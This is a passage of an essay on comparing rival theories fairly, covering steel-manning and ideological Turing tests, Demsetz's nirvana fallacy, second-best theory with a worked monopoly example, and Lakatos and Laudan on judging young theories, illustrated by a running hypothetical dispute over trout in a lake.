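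These tests were easy because no one could ask the writers questions. After reading one newspaper article, Lind could write 100 words about fertiliser, algae and oxygen that would pass for a believer's. The results are also mixed, as the same article mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Barack Obama's health care law.

Even a long interrogation compares the critic only with the believers taking part. If the other five had learned the fertiliser theory from the campaigners' leaflet, Lind could pass only by saying that fertiliser poisons trout. He could understand the leaflet's readers perfectly and still know nothing about Moreau's case. He needs specialists to judge whether he understands the best-supported version of the theory.

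Caplan also argues that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. He admits that this is an imperfect guide, and his own explanation of who would win the test makes it look weaker. Economists at Princeton learn Krugman's kind of economics in their courses, he says, whereas Krugman would have to study libertarianism in his spare time. If so, the number of well-informed dissenters from a theory depends heavily on what universities teach. Passing the test shows that a critic isn't rejecting the theory out of ignorance, but we still need evidence to decide whether the theory is true.

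### The iron man

Some critics recognise that an opponent's argument is bad and answer a better one. Aikin and Casey, who distinguished the straw, weak and hollow man, think this can also be a fallacy. In *Don’t Feed The Trolls* they call it the iron man, in which one person replaces another's indefensible argument with a more defensible one, often for the benefit of an audience.

Their main example is a television interview from January 2012. Lesley Stahl of CBS asked Eric Cantor, a leading Republican in Congress, how his party could oppose all tax rises in Ronald Reagan's name when Reagan himself had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had. Stahl was right, but a blogger called Jim Hoft defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax had fallen from 70 to 28 percent under Reagan. That supports a different claim, that Reagan cut taxes on balance. Hoft presented it as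 proof that Cantor was right and accused Stahl of dishonesty. By improving what Cantor had said, Hoft made Stahl's accurate question look like an attack on a straw man.

Aikin and Casey accept some repairs to other people's arguments. A teacher who restates a student's clumsy point in a stronger form, for example, may show the student how to argue better. They count the practice as a fallacy when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when there isn't time for it, when it encourages more bad arguments, or when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man. The first three conditions mostly concern the good use of time. The last matters most for comparing theories, because it changes the record of who has answered whom.

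In the biologists' dispute, suppose Lind thinks Moreau ought to rely on a record of algae in the mud, and so writes that she does. If someone later finds that the mud shows nothing unusual, readers will fault Moreau for a failed prediction she never made.

A repair can also turn the rival theory into something closer to the critic's own. Lind knows that warm water holds less oxygen than cold, so he may think the most sensible form of Moreau's theory is that fertiliser made the effects of warming worse. He can accept that, and he may believe he has been generous. But Moreau thinks fertiliser caused most of the decline, and the repaired version leaves out her evidence from the two warmed lakes without farms. Bensinger quotes a similar complaint from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that steel-man versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

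Finally, repairing a bad argument can protect it from the criticism it deserves. Lind showed that the logbooks prove nothing, because anglers were making fewer trips. An ally of Moreau might reply that she must have meant the catch per trip. That would be a better argument if anyone had worked out the catch per trip. Until someone does, the evidence still favours her theory by 24 to 1. If the catch per trip turned out to have dropped in the right year, and that was 3 times as probable on her theory as on Lind's, the ratio would rise to 72 to 1. A steady catch per trip might be only half as probable on her theory as on Lind's, in which case finding one would reduce the ratio to 12 to 1.

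### Whether to steel-man at all

Bensinger accepts that steel-manning is useful for thinking up new arguments, but he doesn't want it to be a standard part of disagreement. What someone believes is a factual question, he says, and steel-manning treats it as a game in which every player must get a fair share of the points. Replacing people's mistaken beliefs with better ones makes it harder to notice the mistakes and to understand why those people act as they do. He would rather have each side try to pass the other's ideological Turing test by describing the other's beliefs and reasoning correctly. In his version, imitating the other side's style doesn't matter, so Somin's lack of aggression wouldn't count against him.

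He draws on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks steel-manning is for people who have met only a garbled account of a subject. Someone who has only heard a mystic explain quantum mechanics should try to imagine what a sensible physicist might say, but someone who can talk to a physicist would do better to ask. Yudkowsky warns that a steel man is usually weaker than the other person's real argument. He says that anyone who wants to invent better arguments should do so, but "don't drag the other person into it".

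The best reply comes from Zack Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis is usually much more interested in understanding the world than in understanding other people's pictures of it. He couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and doesn't think this matters much, since his time is limited and he already has strong reasons to doubt that it exists. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass for him before they speak, because he would then hear about fewer of his errors. When a criticism of his ideas is faulty but fixable, he wants to fix it and see whether the improved version exposes a real weakness. Programmers improve their colleagues' suggestions in the same way, so routinely that they have no name for it.

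Davis concedes that some people who believe they are steel-manning make the argument worse, and that the ideological Turing test is then the right remedy, though he thinks it should rarely be needed. A commenter on his post suggested that steel-manning suits positions and the Turing test suits people. That seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement. Bensinger is mainly worried about conversations in which one person keeps misdescribing the other, while Davis is thinking about two people working on the same problem.

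They still differ over how much a critic has to understand before trying a repair. Davis expects ordinary reading to be enough, but authors leave out reasons that seem too obvious to mention or would take too long to explain. Suppose the deep water where the trout spend the summer has hardly warmed, and Moreau never says so because every specialist on the lake knows it. Lind could spend a month improving Moreau's argument about the logbooks and miss a much better one that she would have given him in a minute. So even someone who cares only about the trout has good reason to ask her first.

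Davis is right, though, that we shouldn't require this of every critic. A chemist who couldn't explain either theory might still notice that someone had miscalibrated the oxygen meter. Only a critic who wants to judge the whole theory needs to be able to state it.

### State, check, then repair

Lind should begin with a paragraph that gives Moreau's claim and her main reasons, quoting her where the exact word matters, as "most" does. He should then send it to her and ask whether it is accurate. He should also ask whether she has actually argued all of it, to guard against an iron man, and which important reason it leaves out, to guard against a weak man. If she won't reply, another supporter of the same version can check it. If Lind and Moreau can no longer speak civilly, a colleague they both trust can pass the paragraph between them. Rogers himself proposed something similar. These steps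 may be too much work for a letter to the local newspaper, but they add little time to a scientific review, which takes months.

Lind should criticise Moreau's argument as she gave it before he suggests an improvement. He might write that the logbooks don't show a fall in trout numbers, and that the catch per trip would be a better measure. He should add that this suggestion is his own, that Moreau hasn't endorsed it, and that no one has yet done the calculation. His readers could then see that her argument failed and what might replace it. If someone does the calculation and it favours fertiliser, Moreau's theory gains support even though Lind thought of the test.

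## Setting an ideal against a real alternative

Lind and Moreau disagree about what killed the trout, and local councillors can also disagree about how the council should respond. One wants an inspector to limit how much fertiliser each farm uses, while another would leave farmers and anglers to make their own agreements. These are rival theories too, since each councillor predicts that one arrangement would work better. Someone can describe both arrangements accurately and still compare them unfairly, by judging one as it works in practice and the other as it would work if nothing went wrong. The best-known discussion of this mistake grew out of a dispute about who should pay for inventions.

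### Arrow on the market for inventions

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) asked whether competing firms spend the right amount on research. He compared the real economy with an ideal one in which people can buy a contract for any eventuality, such as one that delivers wheat only if the rains fail. In that economy anyone could insure against any loss, so nobody would turn down a worthwhile project because it was risky. Arrow gave three reasons why real markets for invention fall short of this ideal.

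Inventors can't insure themselves against failure. Insurance that paid for unsuccessful research would weaken their incentive to succeed, just as fire insurance weakens the motive for preventing fires. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Large companies can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

Inventors also can't collect payment from everyone who benefits. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose ought to pay for the discovery, and so should another inventor who hears of it and tests similar metals. No workable patent system could track all these debts. Selling the information privately is difficult too, because buyers don't know what it is worth until they have heard it, and then they no longer need to pay.

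Any number of people can use the same piece of knowledge without using it up, so ideally it should cost no more than the expense of passing it on. But at that price the inventor earns nothing. A patent lets the inventor charge more, but then some people who could have used the invention go without it.

Arrow expected a free enterprise economy to invest too little in research, especially basic research. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, to finance invention.

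### Demsetz's reply

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, accepted that markets fall short of Arrow's ideal but denied that this makes them inefficient. He objected that Arrow had found faults in one arrangement and recommended another. In the speech *Alligators in Nirvana*, Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrates this objection with a story from the economist George Stigler. The judge of a singing contest hears the first of two singers, notices some mistakes, and gives the prize to the second without hearing her.

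Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage in which Demsetz named the nirvana approach. People who take it "seek to discover discrepancies between the ideal and the real", and conclude from any discrepancy that the real arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz preferred what he called the comparative institution approach, which means comparing the real arrangements available to see which would cope best with the problem. People who take this approach can still use an ideal as a standard for measuring how far each real arrangement falls short.

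Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three fallacies. One of them, the "grass is always greener" fallacy, is to assume that the government would do better than the market without examining how the government would do so. Peirce quotes Demsetz's complaint that Arrow had shown only that, for an optimal allocation, "it would be necessary to remove the nonoptimalities".

The fallacy of the free lunch is to call something wasteful when fixing it would cost more than the fix is worth. Arrow had pointed out that real economies lack most of the contracts in his ideal one. Demsetz argued that if creating those contracts would cost more than people would gain from them, we would be better off without them. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, he compared uninsured risks to iron ore that mining companies leave in the ground because it costs too much to dig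 out, which no one considers inefficient.

The Fraser Institute chapter also gives an example from a textbook by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Economists had long advised governments to subsidise certain monopolies and make them sell at the cost of producing one more unit. Stiglitz objected that this advice ignores how the government would raise the money, since taxes do economic damage of their own.

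The "people could be different" fallacy is to blame an arrangement for a human trait that would cause trouble under any arrangement. If insured people become careless, a system that works only for careful people isn't a real alternative. Replacing businesses with officials doesn't remove the trait, since officials are people too. Demsetz granted that a government might be willing to take more risks than private investors, but he wanted evidence. He thought politicians were so afraid of losing office that they held back improvements to the postal service that might eliminate jobs.

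Some of Demsetz's admirers describe Arrow's argument as cruder than it was. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* says Arrow "simply assumed" that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the optimum, and Hazlett's *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* attributes a costless policy remedy to him. But Arrow spent the last pages of his paper on the difficulties of government funding. He asked how a government could decide how much to spend, and how it could get good value from contractors paid their costs plus a fixed fee. He mentioned evidence that governments are biased against risky research. He also said that the market underinvests "as compared with an ideal".

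Demsetz knew about these pages, but he complained that the difficulties hadn't led Arrow to reconsider the charge that markets are inefficient. His complaint seems fair, because Arrow had shown what an ideal allocation would require but not that a real government would do better than a real market. The two men's views were fairly close by the end of the decade. In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, Arrow (1969) wrote that market failure "is not absolute", that the alternatives to markets have costs of their own, and that a government with limited means may achieve only a second best.

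In a comment printed with Arrow's 1962 paper, the economist C. J. Hitch made the kind of comparison Demsetz wanted, between two ways the American military had bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army Air Corps flew them against one another. The winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent. By 1962 the Air Force was choosing on the basis of drawings and each company's own estimates of performance, cost and delivery date. Companies made optimistic estimates, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and the winner then had no competition.

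Hitch thought the new system was seriously inefficient, but he didn't conclude that the Air Force should return to the old one, which had worked well in operation. A new aircraft or missile could now cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, and no company could risk that much on a contest it might lose. The old system was therefore no longer a real alternative for the largest projects.

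### On paper and in operation

Suppose we score arrangements for the lake from 0 to 100, counting both the farmers' interests and the anglers'. At present an anglers' club pays farmers to use less fertiliser. This market would score 100 if everyone knew exactly what the fertiliser did and kept every promise. It actually scores 70, because some farmers take the money and cheat. The councillor's plan for an inspector would score 95 if the inspector knew every farm well. Inspection at similar lakes scores about 65, because the inspectors visit each farm once a year and set their limits from old records.

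| Arrangement | On paper | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 100 | 70 |
| Regulator | 95 | 65 |

A councillor who takes the nirvana approach compares the regulator's 95 with the market's 70 and finds the regulator better by 25 points. Treating both sides alike means comparing the regulator's 65 with the market's 70, which makes the market better by 5. Demsetz's point is that we can't tell from the market's 30-point shortfall which comparison will favour it.

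Supporters of markets can make the same mistake in reverse, by comparing the market on paper with the regulator in operation. They would find the market ahead by 35 points, when its real lead is only 5. If inspectors at similar lakes scored 75, the same comparison would still favour the market, by 100 to 75, although the regulator would really be better by 5. The market's perfect score depends on assumptions that no market satisfies, such as everyone having all the relevant information. Stiglitz argues in *The Revolution of Information Economics* that conclusions about efficient markets are not robust once economists take missing information into account.

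The Fraser Institute chapter comes close to this reverse error. It describes the absence of many of Arrow's contracts as "a market success", on the grounds that markets eliminate anything that costs more than it is worth. Demsetz had only asked readers to suppose that the contracts cost too much. To show that they do, one would have to estimate the costs and check whether another arrangement could provide the same protection more cheaply.

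Following this reasoning, Sagoff concludes in *Four Dogmas* that if the cost of arranging a deal is an ordinary cost of doing business, a market in which deals are expensive is just as efficient as one in which they are free. By that definition, the anglers' club would be efficient no matter how badly the lake fared. No observation could count against the club, so there would be no point in comparing it with an inspector.

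Some evidence suggests that economics students hear more about the faults of markets than about those of government. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) cites a study of 23 popular introductory textbooks, which on average mentioned market failure more than five times as often as government failure. This is a rough measure, because a textbook can explain how a regulation goes wrong without using the phrase "government failure". It also doesn't show that the books are wrong about any particular policy.

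A new arrangement has no record in operation. If no similar lake had an inspector, the council could try one on a few farms first. It could also work out how much can go wrong before the plan stops being worthwhile. The inspector beats the market as long as practical problems take fewer than 25 points off the 95 it scores on paper. Making the change also costs money. If hiring and training an inspector costs the equivalent of 20 points, and the inspector would score 75 each year, the annual gain of 5 points would take four years to cover that cost.

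The council should also look for other options. For utilities such as electricity, economists had mostly compared an unregulated monopoly with one whose prices the government controls. Hazlett describes how Demsetz drew attention to another option, in which companies compete to become the only supplier by promising customers low prices over a long period.

Demsetz didn't always follow his own advice. Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, calls his 1967 article on property rights a perfect example of the nirvana approach. In the article's main case, as summarised by Econlib, native peoples in Labrador established property rights after the fur trade made beavers more valuable and overtrapping more likely. Demsetz argued that private ownership is better than common ownership when agreeing on limits is costly. Cole objects that Demsetz examined at length the cost of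 negotiating rules for common land but did not try to estimate the cost of converting it to private property. He also thinks it unrealistic to assume that a community can change its rules only by unanimous consent.

Demsetz did consider some of the costs of private ownership. He thought establishing property rights would have cost too much on the southwestern plains, where the animals roamed over huge areas. Still, if he counted the cost of change for only one of the options, he made private ownership look like a free lunch. Cole accepts that Demsetz may have been right about the advantages of private property, and objects only that the article doesn't establish them. The lapse doesn't weaken Demsetz's 1969 argument, which itself gives a good reason to criticise his 1967 one.

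### Why a step towards the ideal can do harm

When an ideal is out of reach, moving towards it can make things worse. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, satisfying the others may not be an improvement and may even do harm. Economists used to think that removing any one of a market's faults would be an improvement. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of someone who starts on a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. Baking something else would be better than following the rest of the recipe.

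A polluting monopolist shows how this can happen in a market. If the firm sells Q units, the price is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 40 worth of harm to people living nearby. Welfare is what the goods are worth to buyers, minus the cost of production and the harm:

W = (100Q − Q²/2) − 20Q − 40Q = 40Q − Q²/2

The monopolist expands output until an extra unit adds as much revenue as it costs to make. Total revenue is (100 − Q)Q, so an extra unit adds 100 − 2Q. Setting this equal to the unit's cost of 20 gives an output of 40 and a price of 60. Welfare is 1,600 − 800 = 800.

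Now suppose the government breaks up the monopoly but can't do anything about the pollution. Competition drives the price down to 20, and output rises to 80. Welfare is 3,200 − 3,200 = 0. Each unit costs 60, counting the harm from pollution. Buyers value the first 40 units at more than that and the extra 40 at less, and the loss on the extra units cancels the gain on the first 40.

Correcting only the pollution also does harm. If the government leaves the monopoly in place and charges it 40 for each unit, its cost per unit rises to 60 and the firm cuts output to 20. Welfare falls from 800 to 600, because the monopolist was already producing no more than it should.

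| Market | No charge for pollution | Charge of 40 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Output 40, welfare 800 | Output 20, welfare 600 |
| Competition | Output 80, welfare 0 | Output 40, welfare 800 |

Correcting both faults returns welfare to 800. The faults cancel exactly with these numbers, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a real market. If each unit did only 10 worth of harm, breaking up the monopoly would raise welfare from 2,000 to 2,400. In this market, competition is better than monopoly when the harm is below 20 per unit and worse when it is above. The government therefore needs to know how much harm the pollution does to decide whether to break up the monopoly.

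The best setting for one part of an economy generally depends on the settings of the others, unless their effects are independent. Lancaster illustrated this with three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that no one could change, and a monopoly that the government controlled. In an ideal economy, the controlled monopoly would sell at the cost of producing one more unit. But while the other monopoly charged too much, the best price for the controlled monopoly was generally above that cost.

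In the passage that Farmer Hayek quotes, Demsetz treats abolishing a legal monopoly as a relatively safe recommendation, because a government can certainly do it and competition works in fairly predictable ways. But for this polluter, the predictable result is another 40 units that cost society more than they are worth. The proposal compares two real arrangements, as Demsetz wanted, but the government would still have to work out the effects.

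The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that getting as close as possible to an ideal isn't best. The answer depends on what "close" means. If we count how many features of the ideal an arrangement has, a competitive market with pollution is closer than a polluting monopoly, although it is worse. If we measure closeness by welfare, a closer arrangement is better by definition. Demsetz's advice to choose the arrangement that diverges least from the ideal is therefore sound only if we measure divergence by results.

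*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that second-best theory may be useful for blackboard demonstrations but can't advance the analysis of public issues. The theorem alone doesn't show which reforms do harm, and Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, agrees that practical advice needs more than the theorem. He also criticises economists who try to restore general rules, because their models often include only a few of the faults of real economies. A warning against general rules is useful to a government deciding about one polluting firm, even if the government then has to measure the pollution.

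*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) extends the theorem beyond economics to the principles by which we judge a society, such as freedom and equality. A society that can't reach the ideal balance between these two should not necessarily aim for the ideal in other respects.

### Cohen's camping trip

The philosopher G. A. Cohen begins his book *Why Not Socialism?* (2009) with a group of friends on a camping trip. They share their pots, fishing rods and canoes, regardless of who owns them. Each does some of the work, and all have a roughly equal chance of a good time. Cohen then imagines the same trip run like a market. Harry is good at fishing, so he expects better fish than the others at dinner. Sylvia finds an apple tree and will share the apples only if she can do fewer chores. Morgan claims the fish in a pond that his father dug and stocked.

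Cohen expects most readers to prefer the first trip, and he thinks it shows the appeal of two principles. One is a strong form of equal opportunity, which corrects for differences in talent and upbringing that people didn't choose. The other is community, in which people care about one another and help without expecting a reward. He argues that a whole society run on these principles would be desirable too, if it were possible.

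Jason Brennan answered Cohen in *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014) with a parody set in the village of the children's television series *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. The characters own farms and shops, trade with one another, and are honest, generous and quick to help anyone in trouble. Brennan then imagines some of them behaving like the rulers of real communist states. He argues that Cohen compared ideal socialism with real capitalism, and that capitalism would be better among ideal people because they could use their own property to pursue their own projects, while any who wanted to share everything could still do so.

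The two books contain these cases:

| Property | Generous people | People as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Cohen's camping trip | Collective farms in the Soviet Union |
| Private | Brennan's village | Existing market economies |

We can learn about the effects of property by comparing two cases in the same column. Cohen's camping trip and an existing market economy differ in their people as well as their property, so we can't tell which made the difference by comparing them.

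Brennan is right that Cohen's story about Harry has this fault. On the market trip, Harry owns his catch, but he has also become selfish. A generous Harry could own every fish he caught and give most of them away. Readers who dislike the market trip may therefore be objecting only to selfish campers, not to private property.

Cohen could reply that the market itself produces the selfishness, because he thinks people in markets are usually motivated by a mixture of greed and fear. If private property makes people selfish, Brennan's generous villagers might not stay generous for long. But this is a causal claim, and an imaginary camping trip is not evidence for it. Cohen's critics could claim just as easily that shared property makes people lazy. To test either claim, we would need to study how people behave under each system.

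Brennan's charge fits the book's conclusion less well, because Cohen asks separately whether socialism is desirable and whether it is feasible. He admits that nobody yet knows how to run a large economy on generosity. He suspects the main obstacle is the lack of a workable design, and he doesn't claim to have one. He says we should want a kind of society we may not be able to build, which is compatible with keeping the market economy we have. A politician who cited the camping trip as a reason to nationalise industry next year would be making the mistake Demsetz described.

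Even if Brennan is right that generous people would do better with private property, we still need the record of real economies to judge which system is better for people as they are. An economy that failed under one kind of socialism is only weak evidence about other kinds.

### What ideals are good for

One defence of ideals is that they give people something to aim at. Arrow, who had some sympathy for socialism, writes in *A Cautious Case for Socialism* that the impulse to great change combines a sense that something is wrong now with "a vision of potential right". He adds that we must still check whether the vision is feasible.

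The philosopher David Estlund makes a stronger defence in *Utopophobia* (2020). He argues that justice can require more of people than we expect them to do. A farmer who tips waste into a lake may say he is too selfish to stop, but he could stop if he tried. His selfishness makes him likely to carry on, but it doesn't make his conduct acceptable. Estlund thinks the same is true of whole societies, so a standard of justice may be correct even if there is no hope that people will ever meet it.

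If Estlund is right, we can't refute a claim about justice by saying it rests on the "people could be different" fallacy. The fallacy matters when someone recommends an arrangement that depends on people behaving better than they do. Estlund accepts that we often have to plan for people who won't do what they should. A council would be foolish to rely on the farmer's conscience if it knows he won't stop unless he is watched, even though he ought to.

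The economist Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we don't need an ideal to rank the options we have. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest. In the lake example, the market's score falls 30 points short of the ideal and the regulator's 35, so the market is better by 5. If the ideal were 120 instead of 100, both would fall short by 20 more and the difference would still be 5.

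Sen also thinks knowing the ideal isn't enough to rank the options. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red. The polluting monopolist is similar, because removing one of the market's two faults makes it more like the ideal but leaves people worse off.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied to Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that the step that improves things most now may lead away from the best result we could eventually reach. Suppose the council can choose between two reforms. One would raise the lake's score from 70 to 74 but allow no further improvement. The other would lower it to 68 for a few years and then raise it to 85. A council that looked only at the next step would choose the first reform and miss the larger gain.

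Simmons is right that this would be a mistake, but the council can avoid it without knowing what a perfect arrangement is. It needs to know that a score of 85 is achievable, how to get there and how bad the years in between would be. It can then compare the two reforms over their whole course, which is still a comparison of real options. An ideal could help earlier, by prompting someone to think of the better reform.

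In a passage that Cole quotes, the economist Ronald Coase wrote that thinking about an optimal system "may suggest ways of improving the system". But he thought its influence on economists had generally been "pernicious", because it distracted them from asking how the alternatives would work in practice.

Half a century after Arrow's paper, economists studying invention had still done little of that work. Arrow (2012), in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, noted that participants in both the conference for which he wrote the original paper and its recent successor had made little effort to evaluate how patents and other institutions affect invention. His conversations with lawyers and businessmen gave him the impression that patent protection mattered only for a limited range of products, such as medicines. He asked whether there was really no way to measure how much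 incentive patents provide.

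## Judging a young theory against a mature one

If we compare a new theory with a mature one by counting what each explains, we are partly measuring how much work people have put into them. Over decades, many people have drawn out the mature theory's consequences, built instruments to test it and answered most of the objections to it. A theory that three people proposed last year has had none of this attention.

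Einstein's general theory of relativity shows how much a theory's progress can depend on how many people work on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, describe how physicists worked on it intensively and with great success for about a decade after 1915. From about 1925 to 1955 the theory lay outside the mainstream, and research on it stagnated. Then physicists returned to it in large numbers and produced new results again. Someone who judged the theory by its recent progress would have thought much less of it in 1940 than in 1960, although it was just as true at both times.

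Dividing each theory's achievements by the hours people have spent on it wouldn't be fair either. People usually solve the easiest problems first, so a young theory should progress quickly at the start. Its supporters can also draw on work done for the rival theory. Copernicus, for instance, could use the observations that Ptolemy and his successors had collected.

### Lakatos's research programmes

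The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that philosophers were too quick to condemn theories that had run into trouble. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) takes up Duhem's point that a prediction may fail because of a mistaken assumption about the instruments. People are particularly likely to blame a young theory wrongly for such a failure, because they tend to trust the established theory behind an instrument more than the new theory they are testing with it.

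Lakatos therefore proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, which its supporters have decided not to give up. The core is surrounded by a protective belt of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, and the belt included the number and masses of the planets. A good programme also includes hints for repairing the belt. For example, if a planet strays from its expected orbit, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it.

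The supporters of any programme could protect it in this way forever, so Lakatos needed to distinguish good repairs from bad ones. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that nobody would have expected from earlier versions or rival programmes, and at least some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after his death. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or if their new predictions fail. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia instead, they explained why afterwards.

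Lakatos at first gave credit only for predicting facts that no one yet knew. By that standard, Einstein would have received no credit for explaining the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Lakatos then accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's suggestion that a known fact should count too, provided that no one had designed the programme's hard core to explain it.

He also wanted critics to treat "budding" programmes leniently, because their predictions may take decades to start succeeding. Astronomers did not detect the yearly shift of the nearer stars, which Copernicus's theory predicted, until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published it.

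Even an older programme can recover from a bad period. In the 1970s Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that environmental explanations of differences between groups' average IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos's approach allows for such reversals, but calls this one "at least a bit embarrassing".

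### Accepting one theory and working on another

A programme that looks bad now can still succeed later. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that scientists should therefore decide separately whether to accept a theory and whether to pursue it, which means working to develop it. On his view, acceptance depends on how well the theory solves problems now, and pursuit depends on how fast it has been progressing (summarised in Lichtenstein, 2021, *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*).

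Suppose two theories compete to solve the same hundred problems:

| | Mature theory | Young theory |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved ten years ago | 76 | 4 |
| Problems solved now | 80 | 24 |
| Gain in ten years | 4 | 20 |
| Number of researchers | 200 | 10 |

On Laudan's view, a scientist should accept the mature theory, which solves more than three times as many problems, and should use it in her calculations and teach it to her students. But she can reasonably spend her own research time on the young theory, which has recently solved five times as many new problems. She doesn't contradict herself, because she hasn't said that the young theory is better supported. If both theories kept up their present rates, the young one would need another 35 years to catch up, so she might work on it for her whole career without ever accepting it.

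Duerr and Fischer object that the rate of progress depends on how many people are working, as it did for general relativity. Suppose the young theory had one researcher, who solved two problems in ten years, while the mature theory had 200, who solved four. Laudan's rule would rank the young theory lower, even though its researcher solved 0.2 problems a year and the others averaged 0.002 each. But comparing progress per researcher would make the young theory look better than it is if its researcher had easier problems to choose from. To decide between the theories, we would have to look at which problems each group solved and how hard they were.

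### Copernicus before Kepler

Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and for about sixty years it predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's did. Many historians and philosophers have concluded that the astronomers who accepted it in those years were right only by luck, because the evidence didn't favour it. Vincenzo Crupi disputes this in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), edited by Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, by reviving and repairing an argument by Lakatos and Zahar.

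Planets normally drift in one direction against the stars, but occasionally each one appears to stop and move backwards for a while. Both theories could account for this. Crupi asks whether the core of each theory also connects one known fact with another. He counts an observation as strong support for a theory if the theory implies it when combined with another, logically independent observation, but not on its own.

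Astronomers sometimes see Mars at a right angle to the sun. If Copernicus is right, a planet whose orbit lies inside the earth's can never appear that far from the sun, so the orbit of Mars must lie outside. Outer planets take longer to go round, so the earth regularly overtakes Mars, passing between it and the sun. Mars then seems to move backwards, as a slower car does when we pass it. An astronomer can therefore work out from the first observation that Mars will always be opposite the sun in the sky when it moves backwards, and it always is. This does not follow from Ptolemy's core claims. His followers got it right only by adjusting the circles on which Mars moved to fit the observations.

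Crupi finds nine facts of this kind, all known before 1600, that support Copernicus's core and not Ptolemy's. He thinks some astronomers of the time recognised this. In 1581 Christopher Clavius, who believed that the earth stands still, dismissed Copernicus's success, arguing that an ingenious enough person can derive true conclusions from false premises. Kepler answered this kind of objection in 1596, writing that someone who puts the sun at the centre can also "infer one phenomenon from another", which ingenuity alone doesn't explain.

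This is a good argument against Ptolemy, but by 1600 Copernicus had another rival. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe kept the earth still and had the sun circle it, while the planets circled the sun. Crupi treats this as a version of Ptolemy's theory, because each planet follows the same path around the earth in both, and he leaves out of its core the claim that the planets circle the sun. If we put that claim into the core, all nine facts follow from Brahe's theory as easily as from Copernicus's, since the sun, the earth and the planets move in the same way relative to one another in both. These facts therefore gave an astronomer in 1600 no reason to prefer Copernicus's moving earth to Brahe's theory.

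An astronomer could have thought a moving earth the better idea to work on even if he didn't yet think it the better theory. Lichtenstein argues that judgements about which idea to work on explain more of the dispute than judgements about which theory was already better. When Copernicus began, he had no developed sun-centred theory to prefer. He had to decide that further repairs were unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting again.

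After 1543, astronomers agreed about much of what Copernicus had achieved but differed about what to do next. Many admired how he had eliminated equants, the off-centre points that Ptolemy used to regulate a planet's speed. Brahe and a group at Wittenberg tried to do the same while keeping the earth still. Astronomers also generally agreed that a moving earth conflicted with the accepted physics. Some took this as a reason to keep the earth still, while others, including Galileo, began building a new physics.

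Crupi raises a difficulty for his own account. Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew the same nine facts. If those facts supported Copernicus so strongly, Greek astronomers should have adopted the idea. The historian Lucio Russo believes that some of them did and that their writings are lost. His evidence is indirect. It includes a passage in which the Roman writer Seneca reports that planets only seem to go backwards, as ships under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi favours this solution but admits it is far from the mainstream view.

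A theory's maturity depends much more on how much people have worked on it than on its age. If the mainstream view is right, the idea that the earth circles the sun was about 1,800 years old in 1543, but hardly anyone had worked on it.

### Disputes over what to work on

Lichtenstein finds similar disagreements in the twentieth century. In 1963 the geologists Vine and Matthews set out a consequence of the controversial theory that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. As the rock cools, it records the direction of the earth's magnetic field. If the field reverses from time to time, the sea floor on either side of a ridge should have alternating stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions.

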